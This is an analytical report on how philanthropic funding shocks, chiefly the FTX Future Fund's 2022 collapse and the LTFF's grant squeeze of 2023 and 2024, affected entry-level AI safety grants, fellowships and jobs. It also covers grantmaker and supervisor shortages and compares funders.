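# Funding shocks and the entry-level AI safety job market, 2022 to 2026

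## How money becomes a first job in AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, above all the catastrophic harm that very capable systems might cause. Some of the work is technical, such as testing whether a model does what its developers intended. Some is on governance, which covers the laws, standards and company rules for building and using these systems.

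A small number of donors funded the field's growth. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated in January 2025) cites an estimate of about $9 million for all spending on AI safety in 2017. In 2025 the largest philanthropic funder alone gave about $409 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). With so few donors, a single one entering the field or pulling back can change the number of entry-level openings, which are paid jobs, fellowships or individual grants open to people with no earlier full-time work in AI safety research. A funding shock is a sudden, large increase or decrease in the money available.

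### Five kinds of opening

Donors support newcomers most directly through grants to individuals. The recipient has no employer and lives on the money while studying, doing independent research or preparing to change career. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017, funded many newcomers this way. Its managers announced its closure in August 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now makes larger grants. Its Career Transition Grants offer $20,000 to $200,000 to people who commit full-time to moving into AI safety or biosecurity. By late 2026, BlueDot had awarded 84 of these grants, totalling $5.3 million. Under the terms, the money is not a salary, and a recipient who finds a full-time job returns whatever is left.

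Training fellowships pay newcomers to carry out a research project under a mentor, usually for a few months. Philanthropy covers most of the cost. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known programmes, acknowledges funding from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Fellowships have become the usual way for researchers to enter the field, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of organisations' published material on hiring.

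Nonprofit research organisations pay their staff ordinary salaries, largely from grants and often from several funders at once. For example, FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Taxpayers fund government posts, such as those at the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). These jobs do not need a philanthropist's approval, but some require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, which excludes many applicants however large the budget is.

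AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their safety staff out of revenue and investors' money. People MATS Research interviewed about hiring described two kinds of safety work at these companies. Research teams try out new methods, and implementation teams build those methods into products. The companies tend to fill implementation posts with engineers they already employ, so an outsider without industry experience has a better chance on the research side.

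### The main funders

Most of the philanthropic money passes through a handful of grantmakers. The sums below come mainly from Manifund, which describes many of its figures as best guesses. The figures for the FTX Future Fund come from McAleese. Some money appears twice because one grantmaker may fund another.

| Funder | Source of its money | Amount given | What it mainly funds |
|---|---|---|---|
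| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | $409M in 2025 | Organisations |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | About $60M in 2025 | Organisations that it seeks out |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | The investor Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M in 2025 | Mostly organisations, in rounds |
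| FTX Future Fund | People behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | About $32M, February to August 2022 | Projects of many sizes, until November 2022 |
| Macroscopic | Not published | $30M in 2025 | Organisations that it seeks out |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M in 2025 | University research |
| Manifund | Donors, some of whose money "regrantors" allocate alone | $6M in 2025 | Projects that anyone may propose in public |
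| LTFF | Individual donors, Open Philanthropy and other funds | $5M–6M a year through 2024, all causes | Individuals and small groups |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | $9M, nearly all in 2026 | Individuals and new projects |
| Lightcone Commons | Several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz | About $45M expected from its first round, in 2026 | Early-stage projects and individuals |
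| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Over $130M in preparation in June 2026 | Not yet public; no application route |

### What $1 million pays for

These funders make grants of very different sizes. By McAleese's figures, the median AI safety grant was $25,000 at the LTFF, $100,000 at SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. At the LTFF's median, $1 million would fund 40 grants.

If the same million funds jobs, it has to cover payroll taxes, insurance, rent, travel and computing as well as salaries. McAleese's rule of thumb is that an employee costs about twice their gross salary. At an illustrative salary of $100,000, a post costs $200,000 a year, so the million pays for five posts for one year.

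The multiplier is a rough estimate that McAleese derived from the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. At those ratios, $1 million would fund six posts or three, respectively. The number of grants also depends on whether the mean or the median is used, because a few large awards pull the mean above the median. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. At the mean of about $43,000, $1 million would fund 23 grants. BlueDot's career transition grants average about $63,000, so the same amount would fund roughly 16. Under all of these assumptions, $1 million funds more individual grants than posts.

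The gap between grants and posts is smaller when measured in working time. A $25,000 grant equals three months' pay at the illustrative salary, so 40 grants fund ten person-years of work, compared with five from the five posts. The number of openings may therefore rise in a given year simply because each one is shorter.

For the same reason, the number of openings can fall while total funding stays the same. Suppose a fund for individuals gives $4 million less and nonprofits receive $4 million more for salaries. On the figures above, 20 posts would replace 160 grants. Actual grant counts show a similar contrast. The LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 with its $5 million to $6 million, while Coefficient Giving made 232 grants totalling $409 million in 2025. One of those large grants may pay for dozens of staff, but the organisation that receives it decides how many of them are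 beginners.

### From a donor's commitment to an organisation's budget

Money takes longest to reach newcomers when it funds nonprofit posts. A donor commits money, a grantmaker decides who should get it, the organisation sets a budget, and a senior researcher finds time to supervise before the organisation advertises a post. Fellowships also need a budget and a supervisor, while grants to individuals don't need an organisational budget and often don't need a supervisor.

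The terms of a funding commitment can delay the money. Donors often spread a grant over several years. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy committed $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group. Donors also attach conditions. Tallinn's $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons depended on other funders contributing $10 million. The total of grants announced in a year is therefore a poor guide to what organisations can spend on salaries that year.

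The next delay comes from a shortage of grantmaking staff. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. He argued that if the organisation hired one fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. His colleagues had already closed one call for proposals to free staff for finding founders and starting new projects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports an estimate that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide were making AI safety grants.

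Muehlhauser was recruiting when he wrote this, and readers questioned his claim. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he said could each make good use of another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient Giving could not do as SFF does and bring in part-time evaluators, who direct millions to groups like these within a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can stay short of money for several reasons: it may want funders other than Coefficient Giving, its extra spending may fall below the return Coefficient Giving looks for, or its request may be waiting for someone to examine it. Only the last of these is a shortage of grantmakers. Another reader estimated that the field had one grantmaker for about every 28 workers, which hardly suggests a shortage. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with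 the number of people who could work in the field if funded, but nobody in the exchange had a figure for that. The evidence that Coefficient Giving is short of staff is fairly strong, but the claim that this shortage holds back most of the field's money relies on insiders' accounts.

How long applicants wait depends on the route:

- BlueDot takes five days on average for grants of up to $20,000, and about two weeks for career transition grants.
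- Coefficient Giving aimed to review applications for its own career grants within six weeks, before it handed that programme to BlueDot in September 2026.
- The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched when it closed the LTFF, states six to eight weeks and warns of longer waits.
- SFF closed its main 2026 round to applications on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later.

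However, small grants can be slow or difficult to make. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an outgoing manager listed grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy among the legally awkward ones. Many of these took disproportionate time and exposed the fund's parent charity to risk, and the manager had begun to narrow what the fund would consider.

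Once a grant is certain, the organisation can plan around it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives two examples. Its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, was roughly tripling its capacity. Younger organisations take years to reach budgets of that size. Timaeus, a research group, started in August 2023 with $143,000 that came through Manifund. It later merged into a larger organisation, Resolution, whose $160 million grant Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026. That took nearly three years, and it is a best case, since Manifund uses the story to advertise its method.

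A bigger budget does not always create more jobs. MATS Research found that some large organisations had the capacity to take on more people but could not, because internal rules capped their headcount. Smaller organisations may lack a head of operations, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that without one, an organisation may be unable to take on several more researchers.

### Who will supervise the newcomer?

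Beginners in research need a supervisor to help them choose a question, check their experiments and tell them when to stop. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in the last quarter of 2025, concluded that supervisors are the scarcest resource in technical organisations. Each senior researcher can guide only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work drops. An organisation with money but no spare supervisor will therefore look for someone who needs little supervision, usually an experienced researcher.

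The same shortage means a bad hire does more harm, so employers rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. According to Teichman, this is why fellowships matter so much for getting hired, because they let a mentor watch a newcomer for months. Some of his interviewees thought even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close direction.

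Teichman presents his findings as impressions from interviews and does not report how many of the 23 people named supervision as the main limit. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it runs a fellowship. Muehlhauser offers some support, though he was writing about grantmakers rather than researchers. He said that his organisation could take on only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. That claim comes from the author's own unpublished research, and the unfilled places could equally mean that selectors set a very high bar.

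Advertised vacancies are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026 and found only 6% within reach of early-career applicants. A lack of supervisors could explain that figure, but so could a change in the work. Teichman's interviewees reported that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones do, and the organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A reader of Muehlhauser's post offered another explanation, writing that when rejected applicants ask fellowships and employers for a reason, they are told there was not enough funding. This is one anonymous complaint, but money and supervision can both be scarce, and not necessarily in the same organisation.

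Money can slowly ease the shortage of supervisors. An organisation can pay for research managers, who oversee junior researchers' progress and do not need to be outstanding researchers. But these managers are also hard to find, and a junior researcher hired this year will not be ready to supervise anyone for some time.

Jobs are therefore advertised well after the donation that funds them. A nonprofit that applied to SFF in April 2026 and waited for the money could not start recruiting until October, and would then need to interview, perhaps run a work trial, and wait for the successful candidate to leave another job. When funding falls, the delay before hiring slows probably varies more. A fund for individuals decides each grant separately, so it can stop at its next round, whereas a nonprofit with a two-year grant can keep hiring for a while after its donor has pulled back.

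## The FTX Future Fund in 2022: the openings it paid for and those its collapse removed

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. It opened in late February 2022 to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety research. The five people who ran it resigned on 10 November because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it, was failing. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

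Most of the Future Fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder. The FTX Foundation (2022), the exchange's charitable arm, also named Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as major contributors. All four had made their money in the same group of companies, so having several donors did not protect the fund if those companies failed. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly up to $1 billion, by the end of 2022.

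### Regrantors and the open call

The fund's staff treated 2022 as a test of ways to give money away quickly. One of these was regranting, in which the fund gave outsiders a budget and let them choose whom to support. The program began with 20 regrantors in February and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported in its June update that it had set aside more than $100 million for the trial. By mid-June, regrantors had used about $31 million of this on 168 grants and investments, and more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

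The fund also held a three-week open call. It received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, an acceptance rate of 4% counting quick rejections. Staff found another 25 grants and investments themselves. These totaled $73 million, more than half of the $132 million the fund had given by then.

Newcomers had the best chance with a regrantor. Regrantors made 110 of the 119 grants below $50,000, while the open call produced only six. A regrantor could act on personal knowledge. After reading a paper by Braden Leach, a law student, one regrantor proposed a $175,000 grant for Leach to work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm.

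However, a newcomer had to know a regrantor or be known to one, and the fund did not publish their names. When a reader of the June update asked for a list, others replied that applicants would swamp the regrantors or tailor proposals to their tastes. Strangers therefore could not apply for many of these grants. The open call did less for outsiders than the staff had hoped, since most of the applications that interested them came from people already working in these areas or from the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for people with full-time jobs and no contacts in the movement to develop a fundable project.

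### How many newcomers did it pay?

By June the fund had made 76 AI grants, worth about $20 million. Some of the largest went to established groups. Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, got $5 million. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, got $1.5 million for alignment research with his students and collaborators. The recipients of grants like these decided whether to spend the money on junior posts, and some may have done so.

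The fund's clearest support for beginners was up to $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course on machine learning and AI safety. The course had room for up to 100 students, which works out at $4,900 a place. The fund also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. It made more than 30 other grants, across all its causes, to people developing their skills or changing career. These included $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research and $42,600 to Andi Peng for salary and computing.

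If the summer course was full and about 20 student grants went to AI safety, the fund had paid for roughly 120 places by June. Including all 30 career grants brings the total to 150, but that is probably too high, because some of those grants were for other causes and some may be student grants counted twice. The fund's own categories allow a rough check on the upper figure. Regrantors made 60 AI grants, and several went to organisations, prizes and the summer course, so at most about 50 could have gone to individuals.

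The estimate depends heavily on ML Safety Scholars, which received about 2.5% of the fund's AI money and supplied at least two-thirds of the places. Its students were studying rather than doing research, so counting only research stipends gives 20 to 50 openings instead. The course lasted only nine weeks, so its 100 students amount to about 17 person-years. Grants from July onwards would add to all these figures, but no comparable breakdown of them exists.

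### Totals from $20 million to $530 million

Published totals for FTX's giving differ widely because they cover different periods, causes and kinds of payment. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates AI safety grants alone. The EA Forum's reference page *Future Fund* and Longterm Wiki's entry on the resignation statement by Beckstead and colleagues both give totals for all causes. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays the largest figure, a New York Times count that includes money from FTX and its executives as well as from the fund.

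| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $20M | 76 AI grants, late February to June 2022 | FTX Future Fund |
| About $32M | AI safety grants, February to August 2022 | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| About $100M | Grants for all causes during the fund's existence | EA Forum |
| About $132M | 262 grants and investments for all causes, to June 2022 | FTX Future Fund |
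| About $160M | Commitments for all causes | Longterm Wiki |
| Over $530M | Money given or promised to more than 70 AI-related organisations, including $500M to Anthropic | New York Times |

Without Anthropic's $500 million, the New York Times count for AI safety falls to about $30 million, close to McAleese's estimate of $32 million. McAleese left out grants made after 1 August, saying that recipients had to return many donations from the three months before the bankruptcy. He adds that his estimate may still be too high because the fund may not have paid every grant on its list.

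Among the figures for all causes, the $160 million is probably the $132 million plus about $25 million in grants that the fund expected to make soon. The $100 million is harder to explain, since the fund had announced more than that by June. The fund's total included investments, such as $10 million in a vaccine company, and did not separate money paid from money promised. Either could explain part of the gap.

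### Shares and grants in the bankruptcy

FTX paid $500 million for shares in Anthropic. When FTX failed, the shares passed to its bankruptcy estate, which collects what a failed company owns and uses it to repay creditors. The estate could sell the shares to another investor without taking money out of Anthropic. Because Anthropic had given valuable shares in exchange for the cash, it could keep using that cash to pay its staff.

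A grant leaves the donor with nothing to sell, so if the donor goes bankrupt, its estate has to ask the recipient for the money back. US bankruptcy law allows such claims on some payments for which the failed company got little or nothing in return. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* warned that recipients might have to return much of the $530 million, but that risk applied mostly to the roughly $30 million in grants. The other $500 million was not lost to AI safety, and newcomers could not have applied for it.

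### Grants that never arrived

FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November, after a news report about its finances led customers to withdraw their money. The fund's team had resigned the day before, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), though a later Reuters report dates the resignation to the 11th. *Science* magazine soon reported on stranded researchers. *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding* (Williams) summarised that report and distinguished recipients from would-be recipients, who faced different problems.

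Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge in October 2022 and was still waiting for the $158,000 grant the Future Fund had promised him (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Reuters). The grant was meant to cover fees of about £27,000 and a stipend of £18,000 each year. At the exchange rate Howcroft used, it would have lasted a little under three of the expected four years.

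The money had not come by November, but Kettnaker expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. When he read about FTX's collapse, he did not realise at first that it affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. Howcroft does not describe Kettnaker's research as AI safety, so his case may not belong in a count of openings in the field. But it shows how someone could lose a position they had already started because the fund had not yet paid the money it promised.

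A student in the United States had received more than $150,000 and was trying to give it back, but would not discuss the details. Part of the difficulty was ethical, since prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had stolen billions of dollars from customers.

It is unclear how many others were in a similar position. The same student believed, based on online groups, that hundreds of university students had received $10,000 to $50,000 each. But by June the fund had listed only 119 grants below $50,000, across all causes and types of recipient. Later grants and stipends paid through programmes could raise the number, but the student's estimate looks high. From the fund's announcements, Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with more than $100,000 each, and a total of over $13 million for university projects.

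### Who had to pay the money back

A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's demand that a recipient return money already paid out. Howcroft explained that payments made within 90 days of the filing, from mid-August 2022 onward, could be clawed back. Earlier grants were also at risk. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works outside AI safety, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and passed it on by May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less legal and administrative costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024.

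For a long time, recipients did not know what the estate would ask of them. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its payments to return the money by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused, but it did not mention the Future Fund. About a dozen grantees had contacted the lawyer Mark Felger, who told Howcroft that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand and that many would wait and see. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring a claim, and a junior researcher who spent a grant during that time risked having to repay it out of later earnings.

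In practice, the estate's lawyers pursued the largest donations first. *FTX Examiner Report*, which Molly wrote for Open Philanthropy's legal team in 2024, describes the findings of a court-appointed examiner. The estate's lawyers had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. They had concluded that the smallest donations were not worth the cost of recovery, but Molly knew of many people with grants below $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money.

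The terms of settlement varied. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, returned everything it had received from FTX. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism organisations, settled for $26.8 million, according to Robinson's *EV updates*. One of those organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism, had been among the fund's largest grantees, with about $14 million in grants. By February 2024 the FTX estate expected to repay customers in full, according to Longterm Wiki, which raised the question of why it still needed the charities' money. GiveWell still made its payment three months later.

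For most individuals the threat ended in November 2024, when the deadline for new claims passed. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advised that grantees should be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A demand letter did not extend it. One grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there was six years, though he doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers over a small grant. Another wrote that, with the deadline past, they had donated their entire grant to global health charities. The comment suggests that this person had not touched the money since 2022, in which case the grant never funded the work it was meant to support.

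### Open Philanthropy pauses, then raises its bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but within days of FTX's collapse it paused most new funding commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, gave several reasons in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. People who had relied on FTX funding would now apply to Open Philanthropy, which could then fund a smaller share of requests. Its capital had also fallen with the stock market, and more people were working on these problems.

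Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by almost half over 2022. Karnofsky wrote that this loss would have required a higher bar for funding even without FTX's collapse, so the tightening that winter cannot be attributed entirely to the bankruptcy.

During the pause, Open Philanthropy honoured existing commitments and still made some urgent grants, especially small ones. Its open calls still accepted applications, but staff put off evaluating most of them. This delay could matter as much as a rejection to a newcomer with a few months' savings.

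The pause ended after roughly six weeks, around the turn of the year. To set a new bar for funding, staff ranked nearly all the grants Open Philanthropy had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders, and sorted them into tiers. They also estimated how much they could spend each year without running out of money too soon. With investment returns of 5% above inflation, for example, spending about 8% of the starting capital a year would exhaust it in some 20 years. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

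About 40% of the previous 18 months' spending would have reached the top four tiers, and about 70% the top five. In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate of what would still qualify. These are shares of dollars, which a few large grants to organisations could dominate, and Open Philanthropy did not say how small grants to individuals had ranked, so the estimate does not show what share of their grants newcomers lost. Karnofsky also expected total spending in these areas to stay flat or rise, because there were now more good projects without another funder. The higher bar therefore meant stiffer competition for Open Philanthropy's money more than a cut in its giving. He still expected Open Philanthropy to end support for more grantees than usual, but to give them time to plan.

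Readers disagreed about what should happen to FTX-funded projects. One accepted that the funding bar had to rise somewhat, but argued that only the money had gone, while the projects and people remained, so each extra dollar should now achieve an unusually large amount. He suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they believed in most and starting there. Another wrote that FTX's approval did not prove that a project deserved support, and that giving people about three months' money to move on might be better than funding weak projects for another year. Karnofsky's ranking included grants from FTX-linked funders, partly in line with the first reader's proposal, but those grants also had to meet the higher bar.

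### Emergency money for stranded grantees

Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees in AI safety, biosecurity and community building. They could apply if they had never received their money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors. Applicants filled in a short form and submitted their old proposal instead of writing a new one. Open Philanthropy promised quick answers to people who were in a hurry and likely to qualify, but it judged applications by its usual standard and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction.

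It would not insure grantees against clawbacks. One reader had suggested a guarantee as a cheap way to calm people who would probably never have to pay. Another pointed out that an estate has more reason to sue a student if it knows a wealthy foundation will cover the bill.

Open Philanthropy later recorded $753,162 in support for the career transitions of people affected by the collapse. It did not publish the number of recipients with that figure. If they received about $17,000 each, the average of the Future Fund's grants below $50,000, there would have been about 45 recipients. At $63,000 each, the average of BlueDot's more recent career transition grants, there would have been about 12. Organisations received separate grants, some of which may have preserved junior posts.

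Individuals could also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which funded 37.4% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023, including desk-rejected applications in the total (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That average covers months before and after the collapse, so it can't show how much harder it became to get an LTFF grant.

### Money lost and money only expected

The fund's largest contribution to entry-level openings was ML Safety Scholars, a summer course whose students would have finished before FTX failed. The collapse removed a funder that might have paid for another course, though no second grant had been announced.

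People on individual grants were more exposed. Someone with a summer stipend had probably spent it by November, but someone partway through a year's funding might lose the remaining instalments or be afraid to use what had arrived. If at most about 50 individuals held AI grants by June, then, allowing for later grants, probably dozens of people lost an AI safety opening they already had. This is a guess based on the fund's list, and a survey of grantees could easily change it.

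Much larger sums were only planned. The fund had said it might give away up to $1 billion, but at the pace of its first four months it would have given about $330 million by the end of 2022. Even that pace was unlikely to last, because the staff had no plans to repeat the open call soon.

The regranting budget was more concrete, but most of it, about $69 million, was still unassigned in June. Roughly 35% of the money regrantors had given so far had gone to AI safety, and at that share the remainder would have brought the field another $24 million. Regrantors spent some of it before November. The unspent part had never been promised to anyone, so its loss would not appear in any list of stranded grantees, but newcomers looking for a first grant in 2023 had one fewer possible source.

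## The grant squeeze of 2023 and early 2024

After the FTX Future Fund closed, the LTFF was one of the few places where newcomers could still apply for a grant. It accepted applications from anyone at any time. Its published acceptance rates show how much harder grants became to get.

### The LTFF's acceptance rate halves

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the LTFF paid 141 grants in those 11 months and accepted 19.3% of applications. In the previous 16 months, it paid 327 grants and accepted 37.4% of applications, according to Bergal and colleagues. Both rates count desk rejections, which are applications the fund turned down without a full evaluation.

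| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Money paid | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Grants per month | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Money per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate, counting desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate, leaving out desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The number of grants per month fell by 37%. Applications seem to have risen by about as much. The fund counted 825 in the second period, or 75 a month. It did not publish the number behind the earlier rate, but 327 grants at 37.4% imply about 874 applications, or 55 a month. The fall in grants alone would have cut the acceptance rate from 37% to about 23%, and the extra applications account for the rest. (These figures give a final rate of 17%. The published 19.3% is higher because it counts 159 accepted applications,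 and the fund had paid only 141 of those grants.)

The rise in applications is less certain than the fall in grants. Bergal and colleagues also wrote that the fund received 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. That averages about 74, almost the same as in the second period. The figure of 55 a month may be lower because it leaves out applications that people withdrew or that the fund had not yet decided. If 74 is the right figure, applications barely rose, and the share that ended in a paid grant fell from about 28% to 17% because the fund made fewer grants.

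Among applications that the fund fully evaluated, the acceptance rate fell by more than half. The share it rejected without a full evaluation also fell, from about 25% to 19%, so a rise in unsuitable applications does not explain the drop in acceptances.

McAleese estimates that about two-thirds of these grants concerned AI safety, though the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) told a reader that it had no good breakdown by cause. At that share, AI safety grants fell from about 14 a month to 9. At its earlier pace, the fund would have made about 56 more AI safety grants in the 11 months to March 2024. McAleese's count for 2022 was lower, at 135 AI safety grants, or about 11 a month, which would put the loss nearer 30. Some of the missing grants would have gone to people already established in the field, so the number of lost entry-level openings is smaller than either figure.

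### Why the fund ran short

At the end of 2022, the LTFF raised its bar for grants because less money was available across the field. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Its spending still rose, averaging about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve, enough for about one more month.

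In a second, harsher step, the fund put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of grants that had cleared its bar. It also raised the bar a few more times, now because it was short of cash itself. The bar peaked around September 2023, so reserves had delayed the worst of the squeeze until more than half a year after FTX's collapse.

Donations had been falling for about a year. In an appeal to donors, the fund manager Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), mainly blamed the FTX crash, which had left other organisations with funding gaps to fill. Weak technology shares and cryptocurrencies had probably also made some regular donors poorer.

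In August 2023 the LTFF also lost its most dependable income when Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40% to 45% of its money in 2022, stopped promising a fixed amount. Open Philanthropy instead offered to match other people's donations for six months, giving $2 for every $1, up to $3.5 million each for the LTFF and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects. It would not match donations from funders who gave the two funds more than a combined $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field.

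The arrangement was meant to make the funds more independent of Open Philanthropy. The chairs of both funds worked there, and it covered the whole operating budget of EA Funds. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds and posted as calebp, wrote that after the Future Fund shut down, both sides became keener on having a grantmaker that was visibly separate from Open Philanthropy. People might then disagree with Open Philanthropy more freely, and small projects would depend less on a single funder. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy added that the match would give the funds time to find other supporters.

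But the match made the LTFF's income more sensitive to small donors. Until the match reached its limit, each $1 donation lost would cost the fund $3, compared with $1 under a fixed grant. Parikh expected donations of $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000. The fund thought it could spend $1 million a month well, so about $640,000 of worthwhile projects would go unfunded each month. Even if donors gave the $1.75 million needed to draw the full match, the fund would receive $5.25 million over six months, short of its $6 million target.

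### Who went without

The average LTFF grant barely changed, so the fund cut spending by supporting fewer people. If grants had shrunk as much as monthly spending, the fund could have made about as many as before. A volunteer organiser suggested something similar in a comment on Parikh's announcement, asking the fund to offer promising applicants a third of their budget rather than nothing. Parikh replied that the fund already adjusted budgets, but did not want people to feel they had to accept deals they would rather refuse.

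Lower stipends were another possibility. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, had been setting stipends at about 30% below industry pay, a compromise meant to keep good researchers without attracting people who wanted easy money. After FTX's collapse, he wondered in the fund's April 2023 report whether to cut them substantially, which would lose some talent but help the field cope with funding shocks. He had not decided. The steady average suggests no large cut followed, though a change in the mix of projects could hide one.

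The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* described invented but representative grants at different levels of fundraising, to show donors what their money would buy. Many of these grants covered 6 to 12 months of salary or stipend. In November 2023 the fund published another list, modelled on the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money. A later list, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, included six months' pay for someone to continue independent AI safety research. The fund had used similar grants to bring people into the field in 2022, such as $15,000 for six months of alignment research and $3,000 for someone to study technical AI.

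People leaving training fellowships were especially exposed to the funding shortage. Many participants in SERI MATS (now MATS) asked the LTFF for money to continue the research they had begun there. Habryka wrote in the fund's appeal that these applications were urgent and better than usual, and that lack of money was holding up many good grants. Fellowships could still give people a first opening, but those people were now less likely to find funded work afterward.

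Grant applicants often had no job to fall back on. In early 2023 the LTFF gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 to study the internal workings of a small AI model. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, had encouraged Bloom to apply to AI safety organisations, where he thought Bloom would be more productive. But the posts were so competitive that Larsen expected Bloom to get none of them, and in that case he thought a grant for independent work was well worth making. An applicant in the same position who missed out on a grant that summer could have had neither a grant nor a job.

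Lawrence Chan, another manager, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects in one batch he had evaluated. The fund's actual acceptance rate over the period, excluding desk rejections, was 24%. If his batch was typical, the fund turned down between a quarter and a half of the applicants he would have backed because it lacked money. However, Chan was writing to persuade donors, and one batch is a small sample.

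Grantmakers also became less interested in funding newcomers. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023), John Wentworth wrote that grants for upskilling, recruiting and training junior people now made much less sense to grantmakers. For years they had had more money than good projects, so it was worth paying to train more researchers. Once existing researchers were competing for too little money, adding more became less urgent. Wentworth was an independent researcher living on an LTFF grant himself, and his account was based on conversations with grantmakers.

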